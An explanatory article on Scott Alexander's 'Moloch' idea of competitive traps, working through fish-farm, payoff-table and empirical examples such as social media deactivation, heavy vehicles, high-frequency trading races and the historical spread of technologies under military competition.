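# Moloch and the race to adopt powerful technologies

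## What the Moloch argument claims

In writing about technology and game theory, "Moloch" means competition that drives each party to a choice that leaves all of them worse off. The name comes from an ancient god associated with child sacrifice. Its modern use comes from *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), a long essay by the American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander on why people keep up arrangements that almost nobody likes. The essay's examples include farming and arms races, and Alexander expects new inventions to make such competition worse.

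He took the figure from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", where Moloch is the answer to a question about what has eaten up people's brains and imagination. Ginsberg gives the god a mind of pure machinery, blood of running money and armies for fingers. Many commentators read this as a picture of capitalism. Alexander thinks capitalism is a big part of it but not the whole, and puts a wider question: if everyone hates the system, who keeps it going? His answer is that nobody does. Each person responds to the incentives in front of him, and the sum of those responses is something no one chose. (He doesn't believe in the demon, of course. Picturing the system as a person makes it easier to notice that no person is in charge.)

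Scott Alexander imagines a country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. Every citizen would like the rules to end, but the others would kill whoever stopped first.

Alexander admits that this case is contrived, but he draws a general formula from his more realistic ones. Several parties compete for something, such as profit, votes or territory. They get a chance to gain more of it by giving up something else they value. In his words, "Those who take it prosper. Those who don't take it die out." Once every surviving competitor has made the sacrifice, each is in about the same position relative to the others as before, but without the thing it gave up. Then another chance comes up. Alexander calls this a multipolar trap, a situation in which several competitors each make their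 own best move and end up with a result they all like less than one they could have reached together.

This competition isn't quite zero-sum, though people sometimes describe it that way. A commenter on Armstrong's *Moloch* (2014), a post on the forum LessWrong about the essay, pointed out that a game that leaves everyone worse off can't be zero-sum. Rank, however, is zero-sum. Another commenter noted that the economist Robert Frank had already named the pattern a "positional arms race": if every nation buys more bombs, the balance of power is the same as if none had, yet no nation can safely be the only one that doesn't buy them.

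Alexander gives fourteen examples. Some involve deliberate choice, like the garment maker who would pay his workers more if his rivals did the same. In others, nobody decides anything. Imaginary rats on an island give up making art because the sects that spend all their time on food leave more descendants, and cancer cells outgrow the cells that cooperate. He also lists arms races and farming. Hunting and gathering may have been the better life, he writes, but farming peoples outcompeted nomadic ones, so each tribe had to take up farming or disappear. The last four examples, which include education and the US Congress, are milder because competition wastes a great deal without reducing anyone to subsistence.

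### The fish farms

One numerical example first appeared in a long critique of libertarianism that Alexander later put on his blog as Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017). A thousand identical fish farms share a lake, and in clean water each earns $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste lowers the earnings of every farm, including its own, by $1 a month, so if all thousand pollute, each loses $1,000 and earns nothing. A filter stops a farm's waste and costs $300 a month to run, so if every farm has one, each earns $700.

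Then an owner called Steve gets tired of paying for his filter and turns it off. The others see what he earns and start to copy him.

| Farms without a filter | Monthly profit without a filter | Monthly profit with a filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $700 |
| 1 | $999 | $699 |
| 400 | $600 | $300 |
| 1,000 | $0 | – |

In every row, farms without filters make $300 more than farms with them. An owner who turns his filter off also loses $1 to his own pollution, so he gains $299, however many of the others are filtering. Polluting is therefore a *dominant strategy*, the game theorists' term for a move that is best for a player whatever the others do.

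It pays because most of the damage falls on other people. Steve saves $300 and bears $1 of the harm, while the other 999 farms bear $999 between them. That $999 is an *externality*, a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than the person who takes it. The farms together lose $1,000 each time an owner saves $300.

When all thousand farms pollute, they are in a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only his own. An owner who went back to filtering alone would go from earning nothing to losing $299 a month. All thousand filtering is not an equilibrium, since any one owner could earn $299 more a month by stopping. *Moloch*, an entry by Ruby and Ravid in the AI Alignment Forum's wiki, defines the idea as a bad Nash equilibrium that no individual can break out of alone.

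A *prisoner's dilemma* is a game in which defecting is dominant for each player, though all would be better off if all cooperated. In the standard story, each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both kept quiet. The lake is the same game with a thousand players. The country of electric shocks is a different game, because obeying the rules there is a Nash equilibrium (a lone objector dies) but isn't dominant. A citizen who knew that the others had stopped enforcing the rules would stop too. His problem is distrust, as in the stag hunt, whereas an owner on the lake has reason to cheat even if he trusts everyone else.

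Once more than 300 owners have turned off their filters, even the polluters earn less than the $700 they started with, so Steve proposes a Filter Pact. Everyone signs except Mike, who now earns $999, and the pact begins to unravel. Each owner does best when the pact exists and he is outside it. Even a pact that didn't cover the whole lake could help its members. If 301 farms filtered and the rest did not, the 301 would earn $1 each instead of nothing, while the outsiders would earn $301. But each member could still gain $299 by leaving.

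The solution in Slate Star Codex is for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten force against anyone without a filter. On these numbers, a fine of more than $299 a month would be enough to make filtering the best choice for every owner, if Steve could be sure of collecting it. The real example given alongside this invented one is the collapse of the northern cod fishery off Canada, where no fisherman wanted to catch less because his competitors would take what he left.

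The arithmetic assumes that owners care only about profit. One reply, Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, disputes that assumption. A character in the dialogue *Meditations on Mot* asks why we should blame the world's troubles on a lack of coordination any more than on a lack of technology.

### What holds the traps back

If the formula ran unchecked, everyone would presumably be living at subsistence by now. Alexander offers four reasons why they are not.

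The first is spare resources. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the first animals to find it have more food than they can eat, so for a while they needn't compete. He thinks people today live in such a period, and can spend time on art and philosophy without losing out to those who don't. Physical limits also make cruelty unprofitable past a certain point. A slaveholder who tried to save money by denying his slaves food or sleep would soon get less work out of them.

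Competition also sometimes happens to serve people. An Ethiopian coffee plantation may be competing desperately with its rivals, but it has to sell coffee that Americans will drink and offer wages that Ethiopians will accept. This protection lasts only as long as the owners need those people's consent. If a pesticide raises the yield but poisons customers who don't know about it, plantations that use it have an advantage over those that don't.

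The last is coordination, by which he means agreements and some way to enforce them. Governments are the obvious example, but schools that punish cheating and students who shun cheaters also enforce agreements.

Alexander then argues that technology weakens all four. Drugs and tracking devices remove some of the limits on how hard a master can drive a slave. If people could copy workers as they copy software, the copies would soon use up any spare resources. If a robot can pick coffee more cheaply than a person, the plantation no longer needs to please its pickers. If machines could do every job, most people would have no labour to sell and no money to spend, so firms would have little reason to serve them. He grants that the internet helps people coordinate, but argues that it also gives them ways of trading that no government can trace or stop, and that a superintelligence (a machine far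 more capable than any human) would be too strong for anyone to coordinate against. He hopes that a single controlling power on humanity's side might end the competition.

These examples illustrate how an invention could remove a restraint, but they don't show that inventions have done so on balance. The same essay credits capitalist democracies with tying competition to what customers and voters want. His argument also concerns the limiting case, where technology can do more or less anything, so someone could accept it and still think the next invention will loosen one restraint and tighten another.

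### Five premises

The formula covers competition of every kind, down to tumours. Applied to the adoption of a powerful technology, it comes to five premises:

1. Those who adopt the technology gain an edge: they can produce, fight or govern better than those who do not.
2. Rivals must follow or lose.
3. Once all have adopted it, all are worse off than if none had.
4. Afterwards nobody can go back.
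5. AI meets conditions 1 to 4.

Each of the first four claims can be true while the other three are false, so evidence for one does not automatically count as evidence for the rest.

Take the edge first. A baker buys a better oven and makes more loaves per hour than the other bakers in town. If the town has more customers than all of them together can serve, the others carry on as before. Nobody is worse off, and he can sell the oven next year. (This is the restraint of spare resources at work. An edge over someone is not yet a threat to him.)

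Rivals can also be forced to follow when the technology gives no advantage. For example, a large manufacturer might deal only with suppliers who send invoices in a particular format. A supplier who refuses loses the contract, even though the format makes nobody's goods better or cheaper. The suppliers may be no worse off, and the manufacturer can drop the requirement at any time.

The third premise alone would hold if every doctor mistakenly prescribed a useless medicine with nasty side effects. All the patients would be worse off than if no doctor had adopted it. But no doctor would gain by prescribing it or lose patients by refusing, and they could all stop once they found out, so the bad outcome would be the result of an error rather than a trap.

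A town with no rivals might replace its wells with piped water and grow to ten times its size. The wells could then no longer supply it, so the town couldn't go back to them, though its residents wouldn't want to. Economists call a technology *locked in* when leaving it costs more than staying, even if another would have been better from the start. The term doesn't imply that a better one was ever available.

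Combinations of the premises matter more in practice. The first two without the third describe ordinary economic progress, in which a firm finds a cheaper method, its rivals copy it or go out of business, and customers gain. In a comment on his own post, Armstrong observed that economists generally see it as a good thing when firms cut everything superfluous to compete. A Moloch story also requires showing that what the competitors gave up was worth more than what everyone got for it. This is difficult to show because nobody can observe the world in which no one adopted the technology. It also depends on who counts as "all". In the lake example, the same thousand owners are there at the beginning and the end, and their ranking doesn't change. When farmers displace hunters, the hunters may no longer be around to compare outcomes, and the farmers may have no complaint.

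If running without a filter counts as the technology, the lake satisfies the first three premises but fails the fourth. A single owner can't afford to go back to filtering, but if all thousand go back together, each gains $700 a month. So "nobody can go back" covers two different claims. *Unilateral exit* means that one party gives up a technology while its rivals keep it; *joint exit* means that all give it up together. A prisoner's dilemma rules out the first and makes the second attractive, provided someone can enforce it. Alexander writes that the sacrificed value is "gone forever", but his fish farmers could recover theirs through an enforced joint exit. For joint exit to fail as well, something else must have changed since the technology was adopted, as in the town that outgrew its wells.

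The fifth premise requires all four conditions to hold for AI. Showing that AI makes its users more productive would establish only the first. The companies that build AI systems, the firms that use them and the armies that might depend on them also face different rivals and different consequences if they hold back, so some of them could be in a trap while others are not.

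## When competition to adopt a technology is a trap

Suppose two firms, A and B, sell to the same customers, and each must decide whether to adopt a new technology. The numbers below represent how well each firm does by its own standards, with A's first.

| | B holds back | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A adopts** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by adopting and 3 by holding back. If B adopts, A gets 2 by adopting and only 1 by holding back. So A does better by adopting, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both adopt and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by both holding back.

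Like the fish farmers, the two firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. They are trapped in an exact sense, because adopting is each party's best choice whatever the others do, yet every party would rather that none had adopted than that all had. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preprint on working hours and AI, lists five conditions for such a trap, the last of which is that the parties find it hard to enforce an agreement. This condition matters because enforcement is the way out, as it was on the lake. Here, any fine greater than 1 for adopting would be enough.

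A firm can be forced to adopt a technology because its rival has, even when the two are not in a trap. This happens in several situations, and they call for different remedies.

### Distrust, pressure and harm to outsiders

Suppose the lone adopter's payoff is 2.5 instead of 4 and the other payoffs are unchanged, perhaps because the technology is expensive and only worth its cost as a defence. A firm that is sure its rival will hold back now wants to hold back too, since it gets 3 rather than 2.5, but a firm that expects its rival to adopt still wants to adopt, since it gets 2 rather than 1. This is a *stag hunt*, a game in which restraint is best if the others also show it, so the obstacle is distrust rather than temptation.

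What A should do depends on how likely it thinks B is to adopt. Call that chance p. Then A can expect:

- from adopting: 2p + 2.5(1 − p) = 2.5 − 0.5p
- from holding back: 1p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p

Adopting is better when 2.5 − 0.5p > 3 − 2p, which means 1.5p > 0.5, or p > 1/3. So A can be right to adopt even if it thinks B will probably hold back, because A loses 1 point by holding back when B adopts, but only half a point by adopting when B holds back.

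The remedy here is assurance. Anything that brings p below one third on both sides could provide it, such as inspections or open books. Even a promise may help, because a firm that believes its rival's promise has no reason to break its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, the firm would gain a point by breaking its promise.

Suppose the payoff for adopting alone is 4 again, but the payoff when both firms adopt rises from 2 to 3.5 each. Adopting is again the dominant choice, and a firm that refuses while its rival adopts falls from 3 to 1. Both firms are still under pressure to adopt, but they end up better off than they started. There is nothing to remedy, and a ban would leave each firm half a point worse off.

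Suppose finally that the same two firms, with the same 3.5 each, run factories whose new process sends smoke over a village. Each factory that adopts costs the villagers 3. The firms together gain 1 point and the villagers lose 6. Society is plainly worse off, but the firms are not in a trap, because neither of them wants to go back. No pact between them is going to help the villagers, who need protection of their own, such as a legal limit or a right to compensation. (If each firm had to pay the 3 points of damage it caused, neither would adopt.)

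Telling these cases apart requires knowing what a lone adopter gains while the others hold back, and how everyone would fare if nobody had the technology. Economists have come reasonably close to measuring both in a few markets.

### What students would pay to be rid of TikTok

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. The students first named the payment they would need to deactivate their own account while their fellow students kept theirs. Then they named the payment they would need if all participating students at their university were also asked to deactivate. Last, they said whether they would pay to have every participant's account deactivated, including their own, or would want to be paid for it.

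A computer would draw a random offer of real money, and a selected student would get it if it was above the price he had named. Naming too high a price could only lose him a deal he would have liked, so he had good reason to be honest. For the group choice, one anonymous student would decide for everybody, and the researchers would pay the others what they had asked for.

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) gives the final averages. TikTok users wanted $55 to leave by themselves and $39 to leave along with others, but they would have paid $24 for everyone to leave. The Instagram figures were $47, $37 and $6.

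These averages give a rough payoff table for TikTok. If a campus without the platform counts as zero, a student who uses TikTok along with everyone else is at −$24. He would need $55 to give it up alone, so as the only one without it he would be at −$79. If most of the others had left, using it would still be worth about $39 to him.

| | Most others stay off TikTok | Others use TikTok |
|---|---|---|
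| **Student stays off** | $0 | −$79 |
| **Student uses TikTok** | about $39 | −$24 |

The numbers are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma. A "product market trap," as Bursztyn and colleagues define it, only requires that people choose to use a product they would rather nobody used, so a stag hunt would also qualify. But the $39 shows that the average student would still want access after his friends had left. If he didn't, a promise to quit together would be enough. Some students do seem to lose interest when others leave, since about 90% of users put a positive value on access when everyone else stays and about 70% do when the others are asked to leave.

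The researchers also ran the experiment with map apps, to check whether the students simply disliked technology companies or the question had pushed them towards a negative answer. Only 5% said they would prefer a world without map apps, compared with 57% for TikTok and 58% for Instagram. Among users who preferred a world without the platform, the most common reason for staying on it was the fear of missing out, given by 76% of those Instagram users and 40% of those TikTok users.

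The result is less certain than it looks in the table. In the 2023 version, only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users were willing to take part in a deactivation, and many of those who refused gave the fear of missing out as a reason, so the most attached users may be missing from the sample. The group choice would only take effect if two thirds of a university's students joined, which the students in the Instagram study thought about 45% likely. People might also pay for a month's shared break from a platform they would not want to abolish. Although 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on the platform in the group choice, only 33% of users said they would prefer a world without it.

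Nor is everyone worse off. Four in ten TikTok users put no negative value on its existence, and on Instagram they were a majority. In the 2023 figures the median Instagram user wanted to be paid $10 for a campus-wide deactivation. So TikTok on campus is a trap for the average user and for most users, and Instagram is a doubtful case. Bursztyn and colleagues oppose a general ban for adults partly for this reason. They would rather restrict features that make it unpleasant to be a non-user, like hiding comments from people without an account. A company can raise demand that way without making its product any better. (Some of the researchers have also founded a firm, Nomo, that arranges shared breaks from social media, so they have a stake in one of the remedies.)

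The same pressure may exist elsewhere, though the evidence is weaker. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked iPhone owners whether Apple should release a new model every year or every other year, 91% chose every other year. But the owners had nothing at stake when they answered, and the survey doesn't show whether a slower schedule would have led to worse phones.

### Heavy vehicles

American families bought more and more pickups, vans and SUVs in the 1990s, partly because they expected a large vehicle to protect them in a crash. That protection comes partly at the expense of people in the other car. People often call this an arms race, and White (2002), in *The “Arms Race” on American Roads*, set out to measure both the protection and the harm to others.

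She used a national sample of police-recorded crashes from 1995 to 1999, including about 136,000 in which a car collided with another vehicle. For these, she estimated how much more likely someone in the car was to die if the other vehicle was a light truck (a pickup or van) rather than another car, allowing for factors such as weather, speeding, drivers' ages and seatbelt use. She did the same for SUVs, for single-vehicle crashes and for crashes with pedestrians and cyclists. She then calculated that if cars replaced every light truck on the road, there would be 3,695 fewer crashes a year that killed other people and 1,435 more that killed the former truck occupants. So for each fatal crash that light trucks prevented among their own occupants, there were about 2.6 additional crashes that killed other people.

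The ratio for SUVs was only 0.44, which would make them a net benefit, but this figure deserves little weight. Her sample of two-vehicle SUV crashes included just 16 fatal ones. The calculation also uses about 4.2 million crashes a year involving SUVs, while a footnote in the same paper gives 580,000. Her count for light trucks has a similar discrepancy (4.5 million against 2.1 million). Using the smaller numbers would lower the estimated protection for occupants and raise the ratios. The published version, *The "Arms Race" on American Roads* (White, 2004), reports a higher ratio of at least 4.3 additional fatal crashes involving others for each one that the occupants of large vehicles avoid. She estimated that every million light trucks that replace cars cause 34 to 93 extra deaths a year among other road users.

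That is a large external cost, but it may not amount to a trap, because drivers might be better off in a fleet of heavy vehicles than in a fleet of light ones. White gives the invented example of a town with ten crashes a year. A crash between two light vehicles costs $15, one between two heavy vehicles $10, and one between a heavy and a light vehicle $25. When every vehicle is light, the year's crashes cost $150. As people switch to heavy vehicles, the total rises to $190 when 40% of vehicles are heavy, then falls to $100 when all of them are. Drivers would be under pressure to switch, but they would not be trapped, because the town would end up better off, at least if crashes were the only cost of a heavy vehicle.

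Pedestrians and cyclists can't join the move to heavier vehicles, and 2,225 of the 3,695 fatal crashes in White's first calculation killed one of them. So most of the measured harm fits the example of the smoking factories better than the prisoner's dilemma. A pact among drivers to buy smaller vehicles would help, but drivers have no particular reason to make one for the sake of pedestrians.

White also explains why the law often doesn't make drivers of heavy trucks pay for the extra damage their weight does. American courts hold drivers to the same standard of care whatever they drive, so a careful driver usually owes nothing for that damage. In states with no-fault insurance, even a careless driver doesn't pay for it. Li (2009), in *Traffic Safety and Vehicle Choice*, estimated the damage at $2,444 over a light truck's lifetime, in 2006 dollars. A charge of about that size would make buyers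 take the damage into account.

More recently, buyers of the heaviest vehicles seem to have stopped gaining much safety from the extra weight. *Study: You're Not That Much Safer In a 4,000+ Pound Car* (Streetsblog USA, 2025) reported an analysis by the American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found little extra protection for occupants once a vehicle weighs more than about 4,000 pounds. The average American car is already slightly heavier than that. The heaviest vehicles still endanger other people. *The scramble for larger vehicles is putting more Americans’ lives in danger* (SSTI, 2024) summarises an analysis in The Economist, which found that the heaviest 1% of SUVs and trucks take more than a dozen lives in other vehicles for each life they save. Someone who trades a heavy SUV for a still heavier one to be safe is therefore mostly making a mistake. Better information might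 change his mind, but it would not dissuade the owner of a small car from moving up to a mid-weight one, because he would still be safer in it.

### A race for microseconds

On most stock exchanges, computers process orders one at a time, as they arrive. When a price moves in Chicago, the offers that traders have posted in London are out of date for an instant. Whoever reaches an offer first can trade at the old price, unless the trader who posted it cancels it in time. Even if everyone sees the news at the same moment, only one order can be first, so a firm gains by being slightly faster than the next firm. But if all firms get faster, the total profit available stays the same. Firms have bought microwave links and undersea cables to get ahead, and have built their trading programs into hardware.

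Economists had trouble measuring this because ordinary market data include only successful orders. For *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) obtained the London Stock Exchange's complete message records for the large companies in the FTSE 350 index over nine weeks in autumn 2015. These records include orders that arrived too late, so they show who lost each race as well as who won.

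Aquilina and colleagues found 537 races per day in each of the hundred largest shares, or about one a minute. The winner was typically 5 to 10 millionths of a second ahead. An average race was worth only around £2, but races made up 22% of trading in those shares. Race profits came to 0.42 basis points (hundredths of one per cent) of the value of all trading, or 0.53 of trading outside the races. Investors were paying a little over 3 basis points to trade immediately, and the researchers estimate that ending the races would cut that cost by about 17%. They estimate that race profits across the world's share markets are roughly $5 billion a year.

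The $5 billion is the prize firms race for, not an estimate of what they spend on racing. Whether the race is a trap depends on how much of that prize they keep. If they spent nearly all of it on faster equipment, they would be about as well off with no race, and the investors' money would have gone to equipment. If they keep a good part of it, they are more like the factory owners, and the people outside the race pay. The study gives some reason to suspect that the leading firms, at least, keep a good part. Six firms won 82% of the races. They did about 80% of the taking from out-of-date offers but posted only 42% of the offers that got taken, so on balance money flowed to them from everybody else.

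The remedy that Aquilina and colleagues discuss works either way. In a frequent batch auction, an exchange collects orders over a short interval and processes them together, so arriving a microsecond earlier within the interval gives no advantage. Nobody has to inspect the firms' equipment or trust their promises, because a firm no longer gains by being the only one to adopt faster technology.

Electronic trading as a whole still looks like ordinary progress. The move from shouting on trading floors to computers has made trading cheaper overall, as the same paper says. The race over the last few microseconds is a separate and much smaller matter, and calling the technology "high-frequency trading" would conflate the two.

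### How common are real traps?

Some critics of Alexander accept that such traps can exist but think he sees them nearly everywhere. José Luis Ricón, who writes the blog Nintil, argues that real prisoner's dilemmas are rare because people generally deal with each other repeatedly. He says they can punish a cheat next time, and sensible people will see that cooperating is in their interest.

Suppose A and B face the choice in the payoff table every year, and each holds back until the other adopts, after which both adopt for good. Let d be the weight a firm gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. Holding back is worth 3 + 3d + 3d² and so on, or 3/(1 − d). Adopting first is worth 4 this year and 2 in every later year, or 4 + 2d/(1 − d). Holding back is at least as good if 3 ≥ 4(1 − d) + 2d, or d ≥ 1/2. If the other firm needs two years to notice, the condition becomes d² ≥ 1/2,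 so d has to be about 0.71 or more. Plenty of firms are that patient, so Ricón has a point.

But besides patience, the calculation requires that each side can see what the other is doing and that the game has no known end, as Dasdan points out. Even then, two firms that each expect the other to adopt every year will both adopt. Repetition also can't deter adoption of a technology that lets the first adopter put its rival out of business, because the rival can't retaliate later. The markets above test the objection, because their participants meet repeatedly. Students deal with the same friends daily and still end up on a platform that the average user would pay to remove. Six trading firms meet hundreds of times a day in a single share and keep racing, though they may not want to stop if they profit from it.

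Ricón's other remedy is ordinary social decency. In Alexander's country of electric shocks, he says, somebody would admit over dinner that the rules were absurd. His family wouldn't kill him for it, and they would tell their friends, until the rules collapsed. This is a good answer to that example, because only distrust keeps the rules in place, and such conversations would reduce it. But it doesn't solve a prisoner's dilemma, where each person gains by cheating even after everyone has agreed to cooperate.

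He does think that people are decent enough to resist that too. He suggests that Alexander need only assume that people are 95% selfish rather than wholly selfish. Whether 5% concern for others is enough depends on the payoffs. Suppose A counts a point for B as worth a fraction *a* of a point for itself. If B holds back, then holding back is worth 3 + 3*a* to A, and adopting is worth 4 + *a*. Holding back is at least as good for A only if *a* is at least one half, so a business would need far more than 5% concern for its competitor. A little concern could still help indirectly, if it made people more willing to support a rule or to shun those who break it.

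Rivals can also end a trap for themselves by merging or forming a cartel. Ricón's example of a merger is PayPal and Elon Musk's X.com, which competed with 100-hour working weeks until they merged in 2000. He also defends some cartels, such as one in which makers of cathode ray tubes managed their industry's decline together. Such arrangements are easier with two firms than with a thousand, and they may leave customers worse off.

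He is more sceptical than most about arms races. He describes two stable outcomes, one where nobody spends on attack and one where everybody spends everything on defence, and says the world is in neither but moving towards the better one. But the prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so his two stable outcomes describe a stag hunt. The real disagreement is over the number in the table that determines whether a state would arm even if it were certain that its rival would not. He cites falling nuclear stockpiles, which are encouraging, but states might reduce them in either game if inspection and enforcement were good enough.

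Zvi Mowshowitz, another blogger, made a more general complaint in *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019). He thought people who despair over Moloch tacitly assume something like perfect competition, in which anyone who won't sacrifice everything for an advantage is soon eliminated. Real competition is seldom that severe. Employers often pay more than the legal minimum, most armies take a modest share of national income, and people's coffee isn't routinely poisoned. Ricón similarly argues that firms have to please workers and shareholders as well as customers, and that they have room to do so.

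The best reply is that a trap doesn't require perfect competition. The table at the start has only two firms, six firms dominate the London races, and nobody on a campus goes bankrupt for deleting TikTok. Slack affects the meaning of "lose" in the second premise, that rivals must follow or lose. In the table, a firm that holds out alone gets 1 instead of 2. If it needs 1.5 to stay in business, it has to follow, but if it can survive on 0.5, it may refuse and accept the loss, as students who stay off social media do. Slack also limits how much people can lose in a trap. A month of TikTok cost the average user $24 worth of well-being, and the trading race added about a fifth to a very small fee. These losses are real but far smaller than those in Alexander's picture, where competitors have given up everything they valued.

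The second premise therefore holds only to a degree, and anyone who relies on it should be able to say how much a holdout loses and whether he can bear it. The evidence for the third premise, that universal adoption leaves everyone worse off than universal restraint, is weaker. Ricón remarks that the owner of an unsafe factory may say competition forces his hand, but if he doesn't care about his workers' safety, he is doing what he wants and isn't trapped. The way to find out is to offer him a binding agreement that covers all his rivals and see whether he signs. The students faced a version of that offer, and the average TikTok user was willing to pay for it. Drivers and trading firms did not face one in either study, so for them the third premise remains a guess.

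## Selection among rival societies and the spread of firearms

One version of the Moloch argument relies on *selection*, the spread of a practice because those who follow it survive, grow or find imitators, whether or not anyone prefers it. This version doesn't depend on whether anyone would sign a binding agreement. Alexander's island rats lost their art in this way. If whole societies compete like that, a technology could spread across the world without any ruler working out that he had to adopt it.

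### The parable of the tribes

Andrew Schmookler (1984), in *The Parable of the Tribes*, applied selection to the whole of civilisation. He was arguing against what he calls the commonsense theory, in which people try out ways of living and keep those that best meet their needs. If that were how history worked, he thinks, ten thousand years of it should have gone better for most people. Ancient states achieved their great monuments by putting to forced labour people whose ancestors had been free. (He uses the pyramids as his emblem. Archaeologists now mostly think that conscripts and paid workers built them rather than slaves, which hardly spoils the point.)

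In Schmookler's own explanation, bands of hunters and gatherers lived more or less within natural limits, but civilised societies could keep expanding. They eventually ran into each other, with no higher authority to keep the peace. All of them could have lived in peace if all had chosen to, but a single ambitious tribe is enough to prevent it. Schmookler lists four things that can happen to its neighbours. The aggressor may destroy a tribe and take its land, or conquer it and remake it for its own purposes. A tribe may also flee to a poor and inaccessible place, or defend itself successfully, which requires becoming more like the aggressor.

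Suppose ten tribes hold equal land and one is bent on conquest. It wipes out one neighbour, subjugates another and frightens a third into the hills, taking the land of all three. A fourth survives by raising an army like the aggressor's. Societies organised for war now hold half the land, although only one of the ten tribes wanted war. The result would be the same whether the first tribe attacked out of greed, religious duty or a misunderstanding.

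Schmookler's parable differs from the prisoner's dilemma, which two firms can escape through an enforced pact. In the parable, "anyone can impose upon all the necessity for power," because an agreement among nine peaceful tribes doesn't bind the tenth.

He passes rather quickly over the possibility that the nine could form an alliance and defeat the tenth, with each keeping only a part-time militia. He would no doubt reply that they would still need some power to do it, but nine farming communities with militias are very different from nine conquering empires. How far the ways of power spread depends on how well the threatened societies can unite, which the four outcomes leave out.

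Schmookler claims less than his bleakest sentences suggest. He says selection for power operates regardless of human welfare, rather than against it. Feeding people and keeping order usually makes a society stronger, so selection often favours what people want anyway. He compares the modern citizen to a dairy cow who is kept well as long as her milk is worth more than her meat. He also accepts that antibiotics, fine silks and the idea of liberty can spread because people like them, and he calls selection for power one very important force among several. His argument therefore bears on whether societies must keep up with their rivals or lose to them, but it doesn't establish that everyone ends up worse off.

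It is also hard to test because, as he notes himself, most of the changes that made societies more powerful over time were useful for other things too. Tractors, for example, help feed families as well as armies, so their spread is not evidence for selection unless someone can show that competition, and not just usefulness, made them spread faster.

### Large scales and small ones

The political scientist Allan Dafoe gives the argument a narrower form, which he calls "military-economic adaptationism": economic and military competition constrains societies and their technologies to particular paths. He offers it as a mechanism for *technological determinism*, the family of views that stress how far technology develops by its own logic and shapes society. Scholars mostly use the term "technological determinism" to dismiss claims they dislike. They usually prefer constructivism, which stresses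 how people's interests and beliefs shape technology.

Dafoe thinks both can be right, depending mainly on the scale. Up close, one sees people arguing, lobbying and choosing, but at a larger scale many of their choices make little difference, because competition weeds out the ones that leave a society too weak. For example, Japan and China both faced Western gunboats in the nineteenth century, but China began comparable economic reforms about three decades after Japan's Meiji Restoration of 1868. Ideas, institutions or particular leaders may well explain the delay, but they matter much less to the question of whether East Asia would industrialise at all.

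He places this inside a wider theory, "sociotechnical selectionism", which allows for selection by things other than armies and markets and treats constructivist accounts as special cases too. A fashion that spreads because courtiers admire it is also selected, in a sense, but this kind of selection need not favor power.

An argument about scale can excuse any counterexample. If a country refuses a weapon for fifty years, or even two hundred, a determinist can say that the period is too short. The argument is of little use unless it gives some idea of how long a society can hold out and under what conditions. Two groups of researchers have used large historical datasets to look for those conditions.

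### Do states adopt faster under threat?

Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that foreign competition explains why new technologies have spread around the world in waves, with many countries adopting many technologies quickly in some decades and slowly in others. New technology hurts people who own the old kind, and those people lobby governments to block it. A government that feels safe from foreign rivals can give in to them.

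They set this out in a formal model. A government chooses how far to support a new technology, while firms that would lose from it offer rewards for blocking it and consumers offer rewards for allowing it. With probability *p*, the country then gets into a dispute with another state, whose strength is drawn at random from between −γ and γ. If the two are close in strength, both escalate and either may win. Otherwise the weaker state backs down and takes the loss. A few more railways could decide the outcome when the range is narrow, but are unlikely to when it is wide, because most possible opponents are then far stronger or far weaker. The ratio *p*/γ measures how competitive the world is, and government support for the technology rises with it.

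To test this, Milner and Solstad used yearly figures from 1820 to 2008 for twenty technologies in some 160 countries, including railways, telephones, tractors and electricity. They measured adoption as the yearly growth in units per person and stopped counting a technology once it was obsolete, so that a fall in telegrams after the telephone wouldn't look like backwardness. For competition, they used a standard index of how unevenly power is distributed. It takes each state's average share (π) of the world's population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel, and energy use, and combines the shares for all *n* states:

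concentration = √[(Σπ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

If four states each hold a quarter of the world's power, the concentration index is 0. If one has 70% and the others have 10% each, the sum of squares is 0.52 and the index is √(0.27/0.75), or 0.6. If one state holds all the power, the index is 1. Over the two centuries, the actual index stayed between 0.22 and 0.42.

States adopted technology faster when power was less concentrated. A fall in the concentration index from 0.28 to 0.24, or one standard deviation, went with a rise in the yearly growth of technology use from 4.26% to 5.6%. Over ten years, that would raise total growth from roughly 50% to roughly 70%. The effect was about a fifth larger when Milner and Solstad left out televisions and cash machines, which have little military use. Changes in concentration also helped to predict later changes in adoption, but not the other way round.

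The main analysis has 82,567 observations, but this overstates how much evidence there is, because concentration has only one value a year for the whole world. A separate test with one observation per year leaves 188, and much of the movement in those comes from a few upheavals such as the world wars. In that test concentration alone accounts for about 40% of the variation in the pace of adoption. Once the researchers add the average level of democracy in the world, its estimated effect shrinks by about a third. It doesn't disappear, but anything else that changed slowly along with the balance of power could be doing some of the work. Milner and Solstad are open about this. They say their timing tests can't establish cause and effect, and that no measure of states' power is wholly separate from their use of technology. (Leaving iron, steel and energy out of the index didn't weaken the result.)

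Their account of Swedish railways helps fill the gap. For more than 25 years the Swedish parliament had refused to pay for railways, and private attempts in the 1840s had failed. Opponents warned, among other things, that trains would spread cholera. Then the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, a few weeks before parliament met. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later became finance minister, compared railways to fortifications, and parliament soon agreed to fund them. Speakers had long known that trains could move troops, but they now worried more about defence. The government put a naval engineering colonel in charge and planned the routes with defence in mind. By the early 1870s it was spending almost 15% of its revenue on building railways.

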